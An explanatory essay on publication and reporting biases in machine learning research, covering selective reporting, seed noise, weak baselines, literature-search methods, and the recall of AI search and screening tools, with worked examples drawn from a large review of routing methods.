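# Publication and Reporting Biases in Machine Learning Research: Finding, Measuring and Correcting Them

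## How a research literature becomes skewed

Most machine learning papers report that a new method scores higher than an older one on a shared test. Someone who wants to know whether a kind of method works will usually gather such papers and check whether they agree. This is reliable only if the papers represent all the research that was done, and often they do not. Teams run experiments they never write up, authors choose which numbers to show, reviewers favour some findings, and readers find and trust some papers more readily than others.

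Medical researchers noticed the problem decades ago. The James Lind Library's *Recognising, investigating and dealing with incomplete and biased reporting of clinical research* quotes the American psychiatrist Seymour Kety, who wrote in 1959 that a positive result "is exciting and interesting and gets published quickly", while a negative one seems dull or mistaken and goes unpublished. Kety expected the trend to reverse once somebody dared to publish a negative result.

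Counts from other sciences suggest that published research leans heavily toward positive results. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites Fanelli's survey of more than 4,600 papers from 1990 to 2007, in which the share reporting positive results passed 80% after 1999 and peaked at 88.6% in 2005. A high share alone could mean that scientists tend to test hypotheses that are true, but the same paper also cites a comparison in psychology by Scheel and colleagues. They found positive results in 96% of standard papers and 44% of registered reports, which journals accept on their question and methods before the results exist. Researchers may choose registered reports for their riskier ideas, though that preference would have to be strong to explain a gap of 52 points.

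In machine learning, a *positive result* is a finding that the proposed method beats its baselines, and a *negative result* is a finding that it does the same or worse. *Publication bias* exists when a study's chance of publication depends on its result. *Selective reporting*, also known as outcome reporting bias, occurs when authors include some results in a published paper and omit or play down others because of what the results were. Publication bias and selective reporting are both *reporting biases*.

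### Systematic error, random error and unfairness

Bias here means systematic error. *Bias in Analytic Research* (Sackett, 1979), a paper on medical studies, defines it as any process, at any stage of inference, that tends to produce conclusions that "differ systematically from the truth".

Random error is different because it pushes a measurement up as often as down. Neural network training, for example, starts from random numbers and takes the data in a random order, and a setting called the seed fixes both. Two runs that differ only in the seed will usually end with different scores. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of language model training, the researchers admit that they had been ranking training recipes as if this noise were zero. When they varied only the seed, they got what they call "the distribution of results produced by doing nothing at all". Any claimed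 effect has to stand out against that distribution.

Averaging reduces random error but not bias. The mean of four runs varies half as much as a single run, and the mean of a hundred varies a tenth as much. But if every laboratory reports its best run, averaging a thousand reports will give a very precise estimate of best-run performance, which overstates how well the method normally performs.

Most machine learning researchers who write about bias now mean models that treat groups of people unequally. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski (2023), in *A survey on bias in machine learning research*, complain that this usage has cut the field off from the older study of systematic error. A model can accurately reproduce a real difference between two populations, with no systematic error, and people may still judge it unfair. A literature can also be badly skewed on a question that doesn't involve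 groups of people, such as which algorithm classifies photographs best.

### Where the list of biases comes from

Sackett's 1979 paper includes a catalogue of 56 biases, sorted by the stage of research at which each arises: reading up on the field, choosing a sample, carrying out the experiment, measuring, analysing, interpreting and publishing. The outline shows the last stage leading back to the first, because researchers read what others have published. Sackett therefore put under reading "positive results bias", the greater willingness of authors to submit, and editors to accept, positive findings.

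Several of the other entries apply to machine learning unchanged. "Hot stuff" bias is the temptation to publish shaky results on a fashionable topic. Data dredging is searching data for any association without a prior hypothesis, and tidying-up is removing results that don't fit the overall pattern. Sackett had little evidence for some entries. For positive results bias he cited only "multiple personal experiences", and he criticized methodologists for naming biases without measuring them. The online Catalogue of Bias continues the project, with a definition, examples and preventive steps for each entry.

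Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski adapted the scheme to machine learning. Drawing on Sackett and on a later medical catalogue by Choi and Pak, which had grown to 109 biases, they sorted more than forty sources of error into six stages: literature review, data collection, data analysis, model selection and training, interpretation, and publication. Their literature review entries include incomplete searches, the exclusion of foreign-language work (absent from Sackett's list) and one-sided referencing, which Sackett had defined in almost the same words. Their publication stage covers prejudice against resubmitted papers, the influence of funders, poor presentation and the pull of prestigious venues. Oddly, it omits the preference for positive results, which they mention only when summarising earlier medical work, although this bias matters more than most of the listed ones to anyone judging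 a body of papers.

### From experiment to reader

For a typical machine learning paper, a team trains its own method and scores it on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks used to compare methods. The team then scores one or more *baselines*, the existing methods used for comparison. A *weak baseline* is one that the team could easily have improved. The paper reports only some of the scores the team has seen. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues, 2024) lists among the common faults reporting only the best of many runs, with no average or measure of spread.

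Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, describe a broader version of the same fault, in which researchers test several ideas against a benchmark and publish only the most promising. This is a form of what psychologists call HARKing, "hypothesizing after the results are known". In a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists that Bell and Kampman cite, 67% admitted to selective reporting and 54% to HARKing. They suggest running the same survey in machine learning. In *hidden selection*, a developer tries several versions of a model in private and publishes only the best score, often on a *leaderboard* (a public ranking of models by score).

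Next the team decides whether to write a paper. A failed method gives its inventors little to advertise, so publication bias can begin here, before any reviewer has seen the work. If the team does write, it often posts a *preprint*, a public version that has not yet passed peer review, usually on the arXiv website. The preprint shows the authors' names and employers, which introduces two more biases. In the *halo effect*, a good impression of the author, institution or venue makes people judge the paper more favourably. In the *horn effect*, a bad impression, from clumsy writing or an earlier rejection, makes them judge it less favourably.

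Computer scientists formally publish their work mainly through annual conferences, and NeurIPS is one of the largest in machine learning. NeurIPS (2025) received 21,575 submissions for that year's meeting and accepted 5,290, about one in four, with the help of 21,921 technical reviewers. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) set the submission deadline for 6 May and decisions for 24 September.

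The NeurIPS (2026) main track handbook describes the steps between submission and the initial decision. Review is *double-blind*: authors and reviewers do not know each other's identity. Reviewers bid for the papers they would like to read, and an assignment system takes the bids into account. Authors can then respond to the reviews, including with new results, but cannot revise the paper. Reviewers confer with an area chair, a senior researcher responsible for a batch of papers, who makes the initial decision with a more senior colleague.

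Several of these rules leave room for bias. Authors may post preprints under their own names. Reviewers must not search for them, but a reviewer who comes across one by chance may still review the paper, so review is only partly blind. The main text is limited to nine pages, and reviewers need not read the supplementary material, so authors can easily put awkward results there. After the decision, NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers, but a rejected paper becomes public on the review site only if its authors opt in within two weeks.

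Small differences in reviewers' opinions also matter a lot near the acceptance cut-off. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski cite figures from the 2012 ICML conference, where papers with a mean score of 2.67 out of 4 were six times as likely to be accepted as papers with 2.33. A mild dislike of resubmitted work or negative results could therefore determine whether a paper is accepted. Semmelrock and colleagues add that reviewers are known to prefer complicated results to simple ones.

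*Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that space played a negligible role in which papers NeurIPS accepted, and that the main track accepted comfortably fewer papers than the venue could hold. The 2026 NeurIPS handbook does list "Negative Results" as a contribution type, but warns that the bar for such papers "is expected to be high".

Finally, the way people find, read and cite papers can skew the literature. *Literature search bias* is error from a search that misses relevant work because of its keywords, sources or limits. One such limit is *language exclusion*, which leaves out work because of the language it was published in. *One-sided referencing* is citing mainly the studies that support one's own position. Papers from top venues also attract more attention than papers of equal quality from local ones. People who compile results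 can leave some out too. *MetaLead* (2026), which introduces a more complete dataset of leaderboard results, reports that earlier datasets recorded only each paper's best results.

Someone judging a field from its papers relies entirely on reading, and the next round of experiments starts from what that reading found, so errors in a literature review matter more here than in building a model. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski think such errors affect a study's final results less than errors at later stages, which is probably true for model building. The skew now also passes to automated research systems because, as *Dead Science Walking* (2026) points out, they are trained on the published record.

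### What is particular to machine learning

All of this could happen in medicine or psychology. Four habits make machine learning more exposed to it.

An improvement of one or two percentage points can be enough for a paper to count as a success, but changing the random seed can often produce a difference that large. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) tests a cautious statistical procedure for such cases and concludes that a gain of one to two points over three seeds should not normally be claimed as significant. Its experiments used small models on two image datasets and one dataset of news articles, so noise may differ in large models.

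Researchers rarely test whether a difference between results could be due to chance. Bean and colleagues, in *Measuring what Matters* (2025), reviewed 445 articles on language model benchmarks and found that 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, as reported in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). Without these checks, readers often cannot tell whether a two-point gain is real or due to chance. The share could be higher or lower among papers that propose new methods.

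Machine learning experiments are also easy to repeat and vary, at least for small models. After a disappointing result, researchers can often quickly train again with a new seed or a slightly different setting, whereas a clinical trial takes far longer to repeat. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), a study of 2,047 benchmark datasets, found that reporting the best of 10 seeds inflates AUC by 0.016 on average, and reporting the best of 100 inflates it by 0.026. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect score.

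Those two numbers are what pure noise would produce. The best of 10 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is 2.51 above, so both numbers imply a seed-to-seed standard deviation of about 0.010. The inflation shrinks as datasets grow because larger test sets give less noisy scores. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* puts it near zero by 5,000 examples. That looks optimistic, because the paper's square-root rule would still leave roughly 0.01 for the median dataset of about 1,900 examples.

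Researchers who propose a new method usually run the competing methods themselves, choosing the versions and settings, and they have every reason to tune their own method harder. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) examines the choice of baselines in research on methods that decide which columns of a dataset a model should use. In many of the papers, the proposed method beats nearly every baseline, but the results are more mixed when independent researchers test the same methods. The win rate also falls as a paper includes more datasets or baselines. McGreivy and Hakim found that most claims of superiority in machine learning for fluid equations relied on weak baselines.

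### One hundred teams and no real gain

A small calculation shows how these habits combine. Suppose a method has no true effect, and one hundred teams each measure its gain over the same baseline. Their measurements are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1 point. Teams that measure a gain above 1 point publish, and the others move on to other work.

In a normal distribution, 15.9% of values lie more than one standard deviation above the mean, so about 16 papers appear. Their average gain is the height of the normal curve at the cut-off divided by the area beyond it, 0.242 / 0.159, or about 1.5 points. Every published number is an honest measurement. The published gains are also close together, with a standard deviation of only about 0.45 points, because the lower part of the distribution has been cut off. A reader who averaged them would report a gain of 1.5 points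 with a standard error of about 0.11. With a thousand teams there would be about 159 papers, with the same average and a standard error of under 0.04, so the additional papers would make the wrong estimate look more precise.

The published average is also a poor guide when the method does work. The same cut-off gives the following.

| True gain (points) | Papers from 100 teams | Average published gain (points) |
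|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 50 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 84 | 2.3 |

In published results, a worthless method and one with a true gain of a full point differ by only 0.3 points. The number of papers differs far more, 16 for the worthless method against 50 for the other, but readers can't use that difference without knowing how many teams tried each method, which published papers don't report.

Real reviewers and authors do not apply a sharp threshold, and a softer one would distort less. Other habits increase the distortion. If each team tries ten independent variants of the worthless method and reports the best, about 82 of the 100 teams clear the threshold, with an average gain of about 1.7 points. If each team instead tests one variant and averages the results of four independent runs, the standard deviation falls to 0.5 and only about two teams publish, though those two still report a gain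 of about 1.2 points.

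## Searching for the relevant papers

In a *systematic review*, the authors set the question, the search and the inclusion rules in advance and report all three. Most people judging a set of machine learning papers won't write one, but they can follow the same steps in a search that takes an afternoon. Without these steps, they tend to collect the papers that are easiest to find.

A large example is *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (Mai, Quy and colleagues, November 2026), a review of research on routing, the methods an AI system uses to decide where to send each input. A router may choose which parts of a neural network process a word, which of several models answers a question, or which of several AI agents takes on a task. The team searched six sources, retrieved 31,132 records and included 2,289 papers.

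### Setting the question and the rules

The question should allow for a disappointing answer. For example, "How does routing compare with a single model that costs the same to run?" is better than "How does routing make models more efficient?", which presupposes that routing helps.

Inclusion rules come next, before anyone looks at results, because a reader who knows what a paper found can usually think of a reason to drop it. Mai and colleagues had three. A paper had to concern a routing decision in a machine learning system, it had to study the routing itself instead of merely using a router, and it had to have appeared in English between January 2017 and September 2026, either in a peer-reviewed venue or as a preprint. (Restricting a search to English has costs of its own.)

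Inclusion rules written in advance often turn out to be vague. After screening titles and abstracts, the team tightened its requirement that papers study routing itself, and the stricter screening removed 3,031 of the 6,878 remaining papers. The team clarified the requirement again after reviewers disagreed about 28 papers, which removed another 430. The first change is easy to defend because the team made it before extracting any results. The second came after extraction had begun and affected some methods more than others, with some families of multi-agent methods losing up to 37% of their papers. The team did publish a log of its changes, so readers can at least see what happened.

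An inclusion rule can also exclude negative results by accident. *Reviewer Assignment Problem* (Jovanovic and Bagheri, 2023) reviewed software that matches papers to peer reviewers. It included only studies that "propose and evaluate a new or improved" approach, so a replication that found an existing method no better than its baselines would not have qualified. The routing review also admitted papers that analyse, compare or benchmark routers without proposing one.

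### Choosing sources and search terms

A search can only find papers that the database holds. *An alternative to the hand searching gold standard* checked whether MEDLINE, a major medical database, held 2,014 clinical trials included in reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews in medicine. MEDLINE held 1,456 of them (72%), and the best search filter retrieved 98% of those. Someone who used that filter and searched only MEDLINE would have missed far more trials because the database lacked them than because the filter failed to find them.

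Mai and colleagues searched two subscription indexes (Scopus and Web of Science), an engineering library (IEEE Xplore), a preprint server (arXiv) and two free indexes (Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex). For machine learning, the site where conferences such as NeurIPS post reviews is also worth searching, because some rejected papers are public there.

A reviewer builds the search terms by listing synonyms for each idea in the question, joining the synonyms with OR, and joining the ideas with AND. The routing team ran four of these searches because the researchers publish in different places and use different words. People who route inside a network write about "gating" and "experts", those who route between models write about "cascades", and those who route between agents write about "orchestration" and "delegation".

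The query should leave out words that describe success, such as "outperforms" or "state-of-the-art". An extra search can combine the method's name with words people use when they test or criticise something, such as "replication", "revisiting", "re-evaluation", "negative results", "fails" or "strong baseline". It should add to the main search's results, not narrow them. Much of the evidence against a method will contain none of these words, because it is in the results tables of later papers that used the method as a baseline and beat it. These results need caution, since researchers have reason to tune a baseline less than their own method, but a search that leaves them out will find mostly evidence from the method's inventors.

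### Including preprints

Mai and colleagues give four reasons for including preprints, the strongest of which is speed. Peer review can take 6 to 18 months, and 81% of the papers they included date from 2025 or 2026. Excluding preprints would have removed about two thirds of the included papers from 2024 onwards.

They also argue that preprints reduce the bias toward positive results and prestigious venues, and cite PRISMA 2020, a standard checklist for systematic reviews. The argument is plausible because preprints don't need reviewers' approval, and they found in their own test that preprints claimed quality gains a little less often than papers with a named venue. But preprint servers still lack the results that researchers chose not to write up. PRISMA is also mainly a guide to reporting a review, so it is weak support for a decision about what to include.

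Another of their reasons is that they judged each paper's methods directly, so they did not need to treat the venue as a sign of quality. This is sound in principle, but it depends on how well they judged the methods. They built their own assessment tool, and in a pilot two assessors gave the same overall rating 77% of the time.

Finally, one of their main conclusions does not hold when they drop the preprints, although they say that the main conclusions do. Across 20 families of routing method, claims of savings in computing were less common where claims of better quality were more common, with a correlation of −0.54. Among the 1,058 papers with a named venue, the correlation shrank to −0.13, which chance could easily produce. Anyone who includes preprints should repeat the analysis without them and report both versions, as this team did.

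Preprints need extra checking and merging. The team found 14 papers that their authors had withdrawn or the server had removed, nine of them because of errors in the method or results. They also merged 338 duplicate versions of papers that had passed earlier checks. Both the preprint and the published paper are worth keeping when looking for selective reporting, because a result that appears only in the preprint is a useful clue.

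### Following citations

Database searches miss papers that use unexpected words, so it helps to follow citations too. A reviewer can search backward, by reading the reference lists of the papers already found, or forward, by looking up later papers that cite them. Forward searching is better for finding failed replications, because a replication has to cite the work it replicates.

Jovanovic and Bagheri followed the references of 47 papers backward and found four more candidates. Mai and colleagues followed citations in both directions from 2,746 papers, which led to 52,912 linked papers. After removing those they had already screened and those outside the date range or field, they examined 40,123. Only ten matched their search terms, and one remained at the end of screening.

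The low yield is weak evidence that the database search was complete, because the team had filtered the linked papers through the same keywords. A paper that used different words failed both the search and the filter, as the team acknowledges. With little work, the team could have read a random sample of the papers that the filter rejected. Even if 500 abstracts included no relevant paper, the true rate could still be up to about 0.6%, by the usual rule of dividing three by the sample size. That is as many as 240 papers in a pool of 40,000.

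### Removing duplicates and screening

More than half of the records in the routing review were duplicates, which is normal when several databases cover the same journals. The other numbers show how much work it takes to get from a search to a set of papers.

| Stage of the routing review | Papers remaining |
|---|---|
| Records from six sources | 31,132 |
| Duplicates removed | 13,884 |
| Titles and abstracts screened | 7,672 |
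| Unclear cases checked at full text | 6,878 |
| Stricter rule applied, versions merged | 3,524 |
| Citation searches added | 3,553 |
| Full texts read | 2,289 |

Two reviewers independently judged each of the 13,884 records and agreed on 92.5%. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, which Cohen's *kappa* corrects for. One reviewer included 55.6% of the records and the other 51.2%. If both had picked at random at those rates, they would have agreed to include 28.5% (0.556 × 0.512) and to exclude 21.7% (0.444 × 0.488), a total of 50.1% after rounding. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives (0.925 − 0.501) / (1 − 0.501), or 0.85. Guessing would produce a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement a kappa of 1. The correction matters most when relevant papers are rare. For example, two people who each include a random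 2% of records will agree on about 96% of them but have a kappa of about 0.

A high kappa means that the reviewers agreed, but they may have made the same mistakes. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026), a paper on screening with several AI agents, warns that rating screeners by their agreement can reward a bias they share. That could apply to the routing review, where a language model helped with the initial sorting. If both reviewers saw its verdicts, they could have agreed because they both followed the model. The timetable makes this plausible. The search ran up to 25 September and the preprint is dated 25 November. Screening 13,884 records at a minute each takes one person about 230 hours, and there were also 3,413 full texts to assess. The reviewers may have started on an earlier batch, but the model probably did much of the work.

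The second reviewer was still valuable. A third author settled the 1,040 disagreements and included 776 of the disputed records. One of the two reviewers had rejected at least 562 of these and would have missed them working alone.

Every exclusion needs a recorded reason. Mai and colleagues used nine codes and published each decision. A spreadsheet is enough for a small search, with one column each for the decision, the reason and all the sources where the paper appeared. Papers whose full text was unavailable should have their own label, because they count as missing evidence and nobody has judged them irrelevant.

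### Estimating what the search missed

We can use the column of sources to estimate how many relevant papers the searches missed. Suppose search A finds 60 relevant papers, search B finds 50, and 40 are in both. Search A found 40 of search B's 50 papers, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all the relevant papers, the total is 60 / 0.8 = 75. The two searches together found 60 + 50 − 40 = 70 different papers, so about 5 are missing.

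Ecologists call this method mark and recapture, and have used it to count fish and waterfowl. The simple formula misleads when the numbers are small, so Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, derived a more exact version for literature searches. One of their formulas estimates the number of missing papers as (papers only A found + 1) × (papers only B found + 1) / (papers both found − 2). Here that is 21 × 11 / 38, or about 6 missing papers, with a standard deviation of about 3.5, so the true number could easily be zero or a dozen.

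Published examples are often less precise than that. Lane, Dykeman and Ferri applied the method to a critical care medicine review that had included 38 articles and estimated that 48 existed, with a 95% interval from 39 to 131.

The formula also assumes that the searches are independent and that every paper is equally easy to find. The second assumption is false because some papers are famous, and any reasonable search will find them. The table below describes a field of 108 relevant papers, 48 well known and 60 obscure. Searches are independent within each group, and the overlaps shown are averages, so some are fractions.

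| | Papers that exist | Search A | Search B | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 48 | 45 | 40 | 37.5 | 0.5 |
| Obscure | 60 | 15 | 10 | 2.5 | 37.5 |
| Total | 108 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 38 |

The totals for A, B and both are the same as before, so the formula still gives 75 papers and 5 missing. In fact 38 are missing, nearly all of them obscure. Both searches find the same famous papers, so the overlap is large and the formula underestimates how many papers are missing. Literature searches usually err in this direction. Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique*, note that the estimate can also be too high, when a paper that one source finds is less likely to be in the other. That would happen if one search covered mostly journals and the other mostly conferences.

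Loe and Jensen (2015), in *Citation Analysis with Mark-and-Recapture*, tested the method on two 2007 reviews of research on finding communities in networks. The reviews cited 43 and 55 relevant papers, with 20 in common, which gives an estimate of about 118 relevant papers in total. A longer review in 2010 listed 112 papers from the same period, and Loe and Jensen call the agreement "surprisingly good". The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 2010 review's author had also co-written one of the 2007 reviews, and the 2010 list may have been incomplete.

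Statisticians can model the dependence between sources when there are three or more, but the estimate varies with the model. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes a search for which one model estimated 82 missing articles and another estimated 127. It is sensible to treat the two-search estimate as a minimum and to make the two searches as different as possible, for example by pairing a keyword search with an unfiltered citation search.

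### How searches go wrong

The most common shortcut is to use a single search engine, which makes the results depend largely on one company's ranking. Loe and Jensen compared the top 500 results from Google Scholar, Microsoft Academic Search and Web of Science, and found that the lists had almost nothing in common for a broad term such as "rechargeable batteries".

Even surveys of literature searching can miss papers because their own searches are narrow. Adamidi, Chatzopoulos and Vergoulis (2026), in *Scientific Knowledge Discovery in the Age of Large Language Models*, reviewed the use of language models to find and screen papers. They used one search engine, excluded preprints and non-English papers, and narrowed 1,589 records to 34 papers. They acknowledge those limits, but do not mention that their query's only phrase for screening was "literature screening", although many authors write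 "title and abstract screening" instead. Zabaleta and Lin (2026), in *SciLitBench*, reviewed computational methods for automating literature reviews and included 888 papers. Their question was broader and covered older methods, but that probably does not explain all of the difference.

The problem with starting from authors one already knows is harder to notice, because the search seems to go well. Their papers lead to those of their collaborators, who cite each other, so the same names keep coming up. Loe and Jensen mention evidence from medicine that trials on the same subject can form separate groups that do not cite one another. A search that begins in one group may never leave it, so it helps to start from several unconnected papers, including at least one by a critic.

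Old keywords miss the most papers in a field that is changing quickly. In the routing review, papers on one kind of method, in which fixed rules divide work among AI agents, rose from 2 in one year to 45 in the next. A list of terms from a 2023 survey would miss most of this work. The newest papers from a first search are a good source of terms for another round, and the search can stop when new terms turn up no more relevant papers.

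### How much language models find

Many people now use AI tools for much of the search for relevant papers. The usual measure of a search's thoroughness is *recall*, the share of the relevant papers that it finds. *Precision* is the share of the papers it returns that are relevant.

Chatbots miss many of the studies that expert reviewers include. In July 2026 Liu, Jin and colleagues, in *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, gave three chatbots with web access the questions of 20 new Cochrane reviews and counted how many of the reviews' included studies each answer cited. The average was 39%, with GPT-5.5 at 63%, Claude Sonnet 5 at 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 17%. Short answers explain part of the gap, since the reviews included 22 studies on average and Gemini listed about four per answer. But even when the researchers pooled all 36 answers to each question, a quarter of the studies never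 appeared. The chatbots also cited larger trials more often, and each doubling of a trial's size raised its odds of appearing by 50%.

The most relevant test for machine learning is *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), which gave AI research agents the topics of 72 well-cited surveys about language models and checked how many of the surveys' papers they found. The best of seven agents in late 2025 found 21%. Three newer agents in 2026 found 21% to 25%, and those that beat the 2025 leader did so mainly by listing more papers.

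These figures make the agents look worse than they are, because experts don't cite the same papers either. In Loe and Jensen's pair of reviews from the same year, the first contained 36% of the second's relevant papers, and the second contained 47% of the first's. That is one pair in a different field, but it suggests that 100% is the wrong standard for this test. An agent that scores 21% is still well behind a human expert.

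Specialised tools do no better when used alone. *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* (Lau and Golder, 2025) tested Elicit Pro, a commercial research assistant, against four existing reviews. Elicit found 39.5% of the included studies on average, while the original searches had found 94.5%. It also found some studies that the original searches had missed, and 42% of its results were relevant, against 8% for the originals. Elicit is therefore a useful addition to traditional searches but a poor substitute for them. AI tools may also return prestigious papers more often, and so miss obscure ones.

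Language models can also write the query for a conventional database, but the results vary a lot. In *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026), the queries averaged 62% recall over 81 medical reviews. Of these queries, 35 found every included study and 18 found none. After refinement, 62 found every study and 3 found none. Anyone using such a query should first check that it retrieves a few papers already known to be relevant.

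Models do better at screening, where somebody else has already gathered the records. Zabaleta and Lin combined the votes of several open-weight models, and the combination caught every relevant paper in a test sample and cut the number of records people had to read by about 90%. But they chose that combination because it scored perfectly on the sample, so the score is partly a product of selection. The sample also contained no more than 52 relevant papers. Their later check gives a better estimate. They read 500 of the 36,816 rejected records and found two relevant ones. At that rate, the models had rejected about 147 relevant papers, against 1,819 that the review accepted at that stage, which puts recall at about 92%. With only two errors found, recall could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 99%. *Multi-Agent Screening* recommends reporting recall as an interval for this reason.

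People also miss papers. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) had a lead researcher, a team of four assistants and several language models screen the same 1,131 records on the social meaning of gaze. The lead researcher, the team and two runs of GPT-5.4 each kept between 82% and 83% of the 316 papers that proved eligible. All of them probably had lower true recall, because nobody checked the records rejected by all the screeners that were used to select papers.

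The two GPT-5.4 runs had identical instructions but disagreed on 94 records, including 29 eligible papers that only one run kept. Together they kept about 275 of the 316 eligible papers and missed about 40, but the two-search formula gives an estimate of one missing paper for these runs. Running one model twice removes some random errors, but both runs share the model's systematic errors, and their overlap makes the search look almost complete. A person paired with a model, or two quite different models, should be less likely to miss the same papers.

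## Including research published in other languages

Mai and colleagues included only English papers in their review of routing, as did Adamidi and colleagues in their review of AI search tools. Excluding other languages leaves fewer papers, which makes estimates less precise and can remove a topic studied mainly in one country. It also biases estimates if the excluded papers report different results from the included ones. Medical researchers have studied both effects for decades, with mixed results.

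### What medical researchers found

The best-known evidence comes from *Language bias in randomised controlled trials published in English and German* (Egger, Zellweger-Zähner and colleagues, 1997). They compared 40 pairs of trial reports, one in German and one in English, with the same first author and similar publication dates. The main result was statistically significant in 62% of the English reports and 35% of the German ones, although the trials were of similar quality. Authors seem to have been more likely to send significant results to international journals. Egger and colleagues estimated that a significant result multiplied the odds of publication in English by 3.75, but the sample was small and the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.25 to 11.3.

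Chinese drug trials show the same pattern. *Assessment of Language and Indexing Biases Among Chinese-Sponsored Randomized Clinical Trials* (Jia, Huang et al., 2020) found trials through registries, so it could include them whatever language their results appeared in. By August 2019, 470 of the 891 trials had been published in journals. Among these, 85% of the positive trials and 62% of the negative ones appeared in English-language journals.

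In their counts, 75% of the English reports were positive, compared with 46% of the Chinese reports and 69% of all reports. Someone who read only the English reports would overestimate the positive share by six points. The error is this small because only 22% of the reports were in Chinese. It would be much larger in a field where most of the work appears in Chinese.

In genetics, by contrast, the missing papers reported significant results more often. Pan, Trikalinos and colleagues (2005), in *Local Literature Bias in Genetic Epidemiology*, found 161 studies from China on links between genes and diseases, only 20 of them in PubMed, the main free index of medical papers. Of the Chinese studies, 48% were statistically significant, against 18% of 309 studies from elsewhere, even though the Chinese studies were smaller. A PubMed search alone would have found significant results in 21% of studies,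 and adding the other Chinese studies would have raised that to 29%.

The two patterns can occur together. Of the Chinese studies, 65% of those in PubMed were significant, against 46% of the rest, so the more positive Chinese work was still more likely to be indexed internationally. But even the Chinese studies in local journals were more positive than foreign ones. Pan and colleagues calculated that if the large effects reported in the 161 Chinese studies were real, about 57 of the studies should have been significant, but 78 were. The most likely explanation is selective publication within China, so adding papers in another language can also add bias.

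For most medical questions, leaving out trials published in languages other than English changes the pooled result very little. *Direction and impact of language bias in meta-analyses of controlled trials* (2002) tested this on 50 meta-analyses that included trials in several languages. The non-English trials reported benefits 16% larger on average, and they tended to be smaller and of lower quality. Removing them changed the pooled estimate by less than 5% in 29 of the 50 meta-analyses, made the treatment look less beneficial in 16, and made it look more beneficial in 5.

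Complementary medicine is an exception. *The inclusion of reports of randomised trials* (2003) reports that language limits did not bias reviews of conventional treatments, but made complementary treatments look substantially less beneficial. *Should we search Chinese biomedical databases when performing systematic reviews?* (Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues, 2015) describes two reviews of acupuncture for asthma. One searched only English databases and found 12 trials with 350 patients and no evidence of benefit. The other added Chinese databases, found 22 trials with 3,058 patients, and reported a significant improvement in lung function. The extra trials may have been biased, so the second review doesn't settle whether acupuncture works for asthma.

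Papers in other languages matter most when they are the only evidence. Hausner, Sturtz and colleagues (2025), in *Searching for non-English literature may be unnecessary for German HTA Reports*, removed the non-English papers from 70 reports by Germany's agency for assessing medical treatments. Conclusions changed for 13 outcomes across four reports, in 12 cases because no usable data remained. Ten studies were responsible, seven of them in Chinese, and the agency had rated all ten as highly biased. The agency now searches only for papers in English and German.

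Jia and colleagues point out that the tests behind these reassuring results can remove only papers that the reviewers found. Most reviewers search English-language databases, which held fewer than a quarter of the Chinese-language articles in Jia's sample. Cohen and colleagues found that only 243 of 8,680 Cochrane reviews had searched any of the five main Chinese databases.

Cohen and colleagues also compared two reviews of the same blood test for rheumatoid arthritis. One team searched ten databases with no language limit and included 151 studies, five of them in Chinese. The other searched MEDLINE and one Chinese database and included 118 studies, 114 of them in Chinese. Only four studies appeared in both reviews, yet the two estimates of the test's accuracy were almost the same. The simple two-search formula would put the total number of studies at about 4,450 (151 × 118 / 4), which is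 probably far too high because the teams searched two nearly separate literatures.

### What is known about machine learning

The large machine learning conferences publish in English, and Chinese laboratories usually describe their main models in English too, but there is also a large literature in Chinese. *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (Ish, Lohn and Curriden, 2019) reports that a search for "machine learning" in Scopus, a commercial index, found 4,365 articles with authors at Chinese institutions, while a search for the Chinese equivalent, 机器学习, in the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the country's largest academic database, found 10,733 results.

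These two counts aren't directly comparable. The Scopus search covered titles, abstracts and keywords, and was limited to authors based in China. Ish and colleagues mention no such limits for CNKI, which also holds theses and conference papers. A student's thesis in Chinese and an English article on the same experiments could appear once in each count. Both searches would also pick up papers that merely use machine learning as a tool. Ish and colleagues concluded that the two literatures were in "rough parity", although one count is about two and a half times the other. The comparison shows that thousands of papers existed in Chinese, but we can't use it to estimate what share of the relevant research an English search would miss.

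The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, included CNKI in its database and warned that its counts of AI research could differ from those of analysts who left it out. Even with CNKI, the counts are uncertain. CSET's *Identifying AI Research* recommended a trained classifier for English text and a keyword search for Chinese text, but CSET had not tested how well the Chinese keywords worked.

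That database no longer includes CNKI. CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) maintains the database, and its *Documentation* lists five sources, none of them Chinese. ETO says that it and many other organisations outside China can no longer get the Chinese sources that earlier versions used. ETO's AI classifiers also run only on papers with an English title or abstract, so they would skip a paper entirely in Chinese even if the database included it.

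Widely used charts draw on this data. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2025) described its figures as counts of English- and Chinese-language publications. The 2026 version counts only papers with an English title or abstract, and warns that its coverage of Chinese research is limited. A reader who sees China's total change between the two versions can't tell how much of the change comes from the database.

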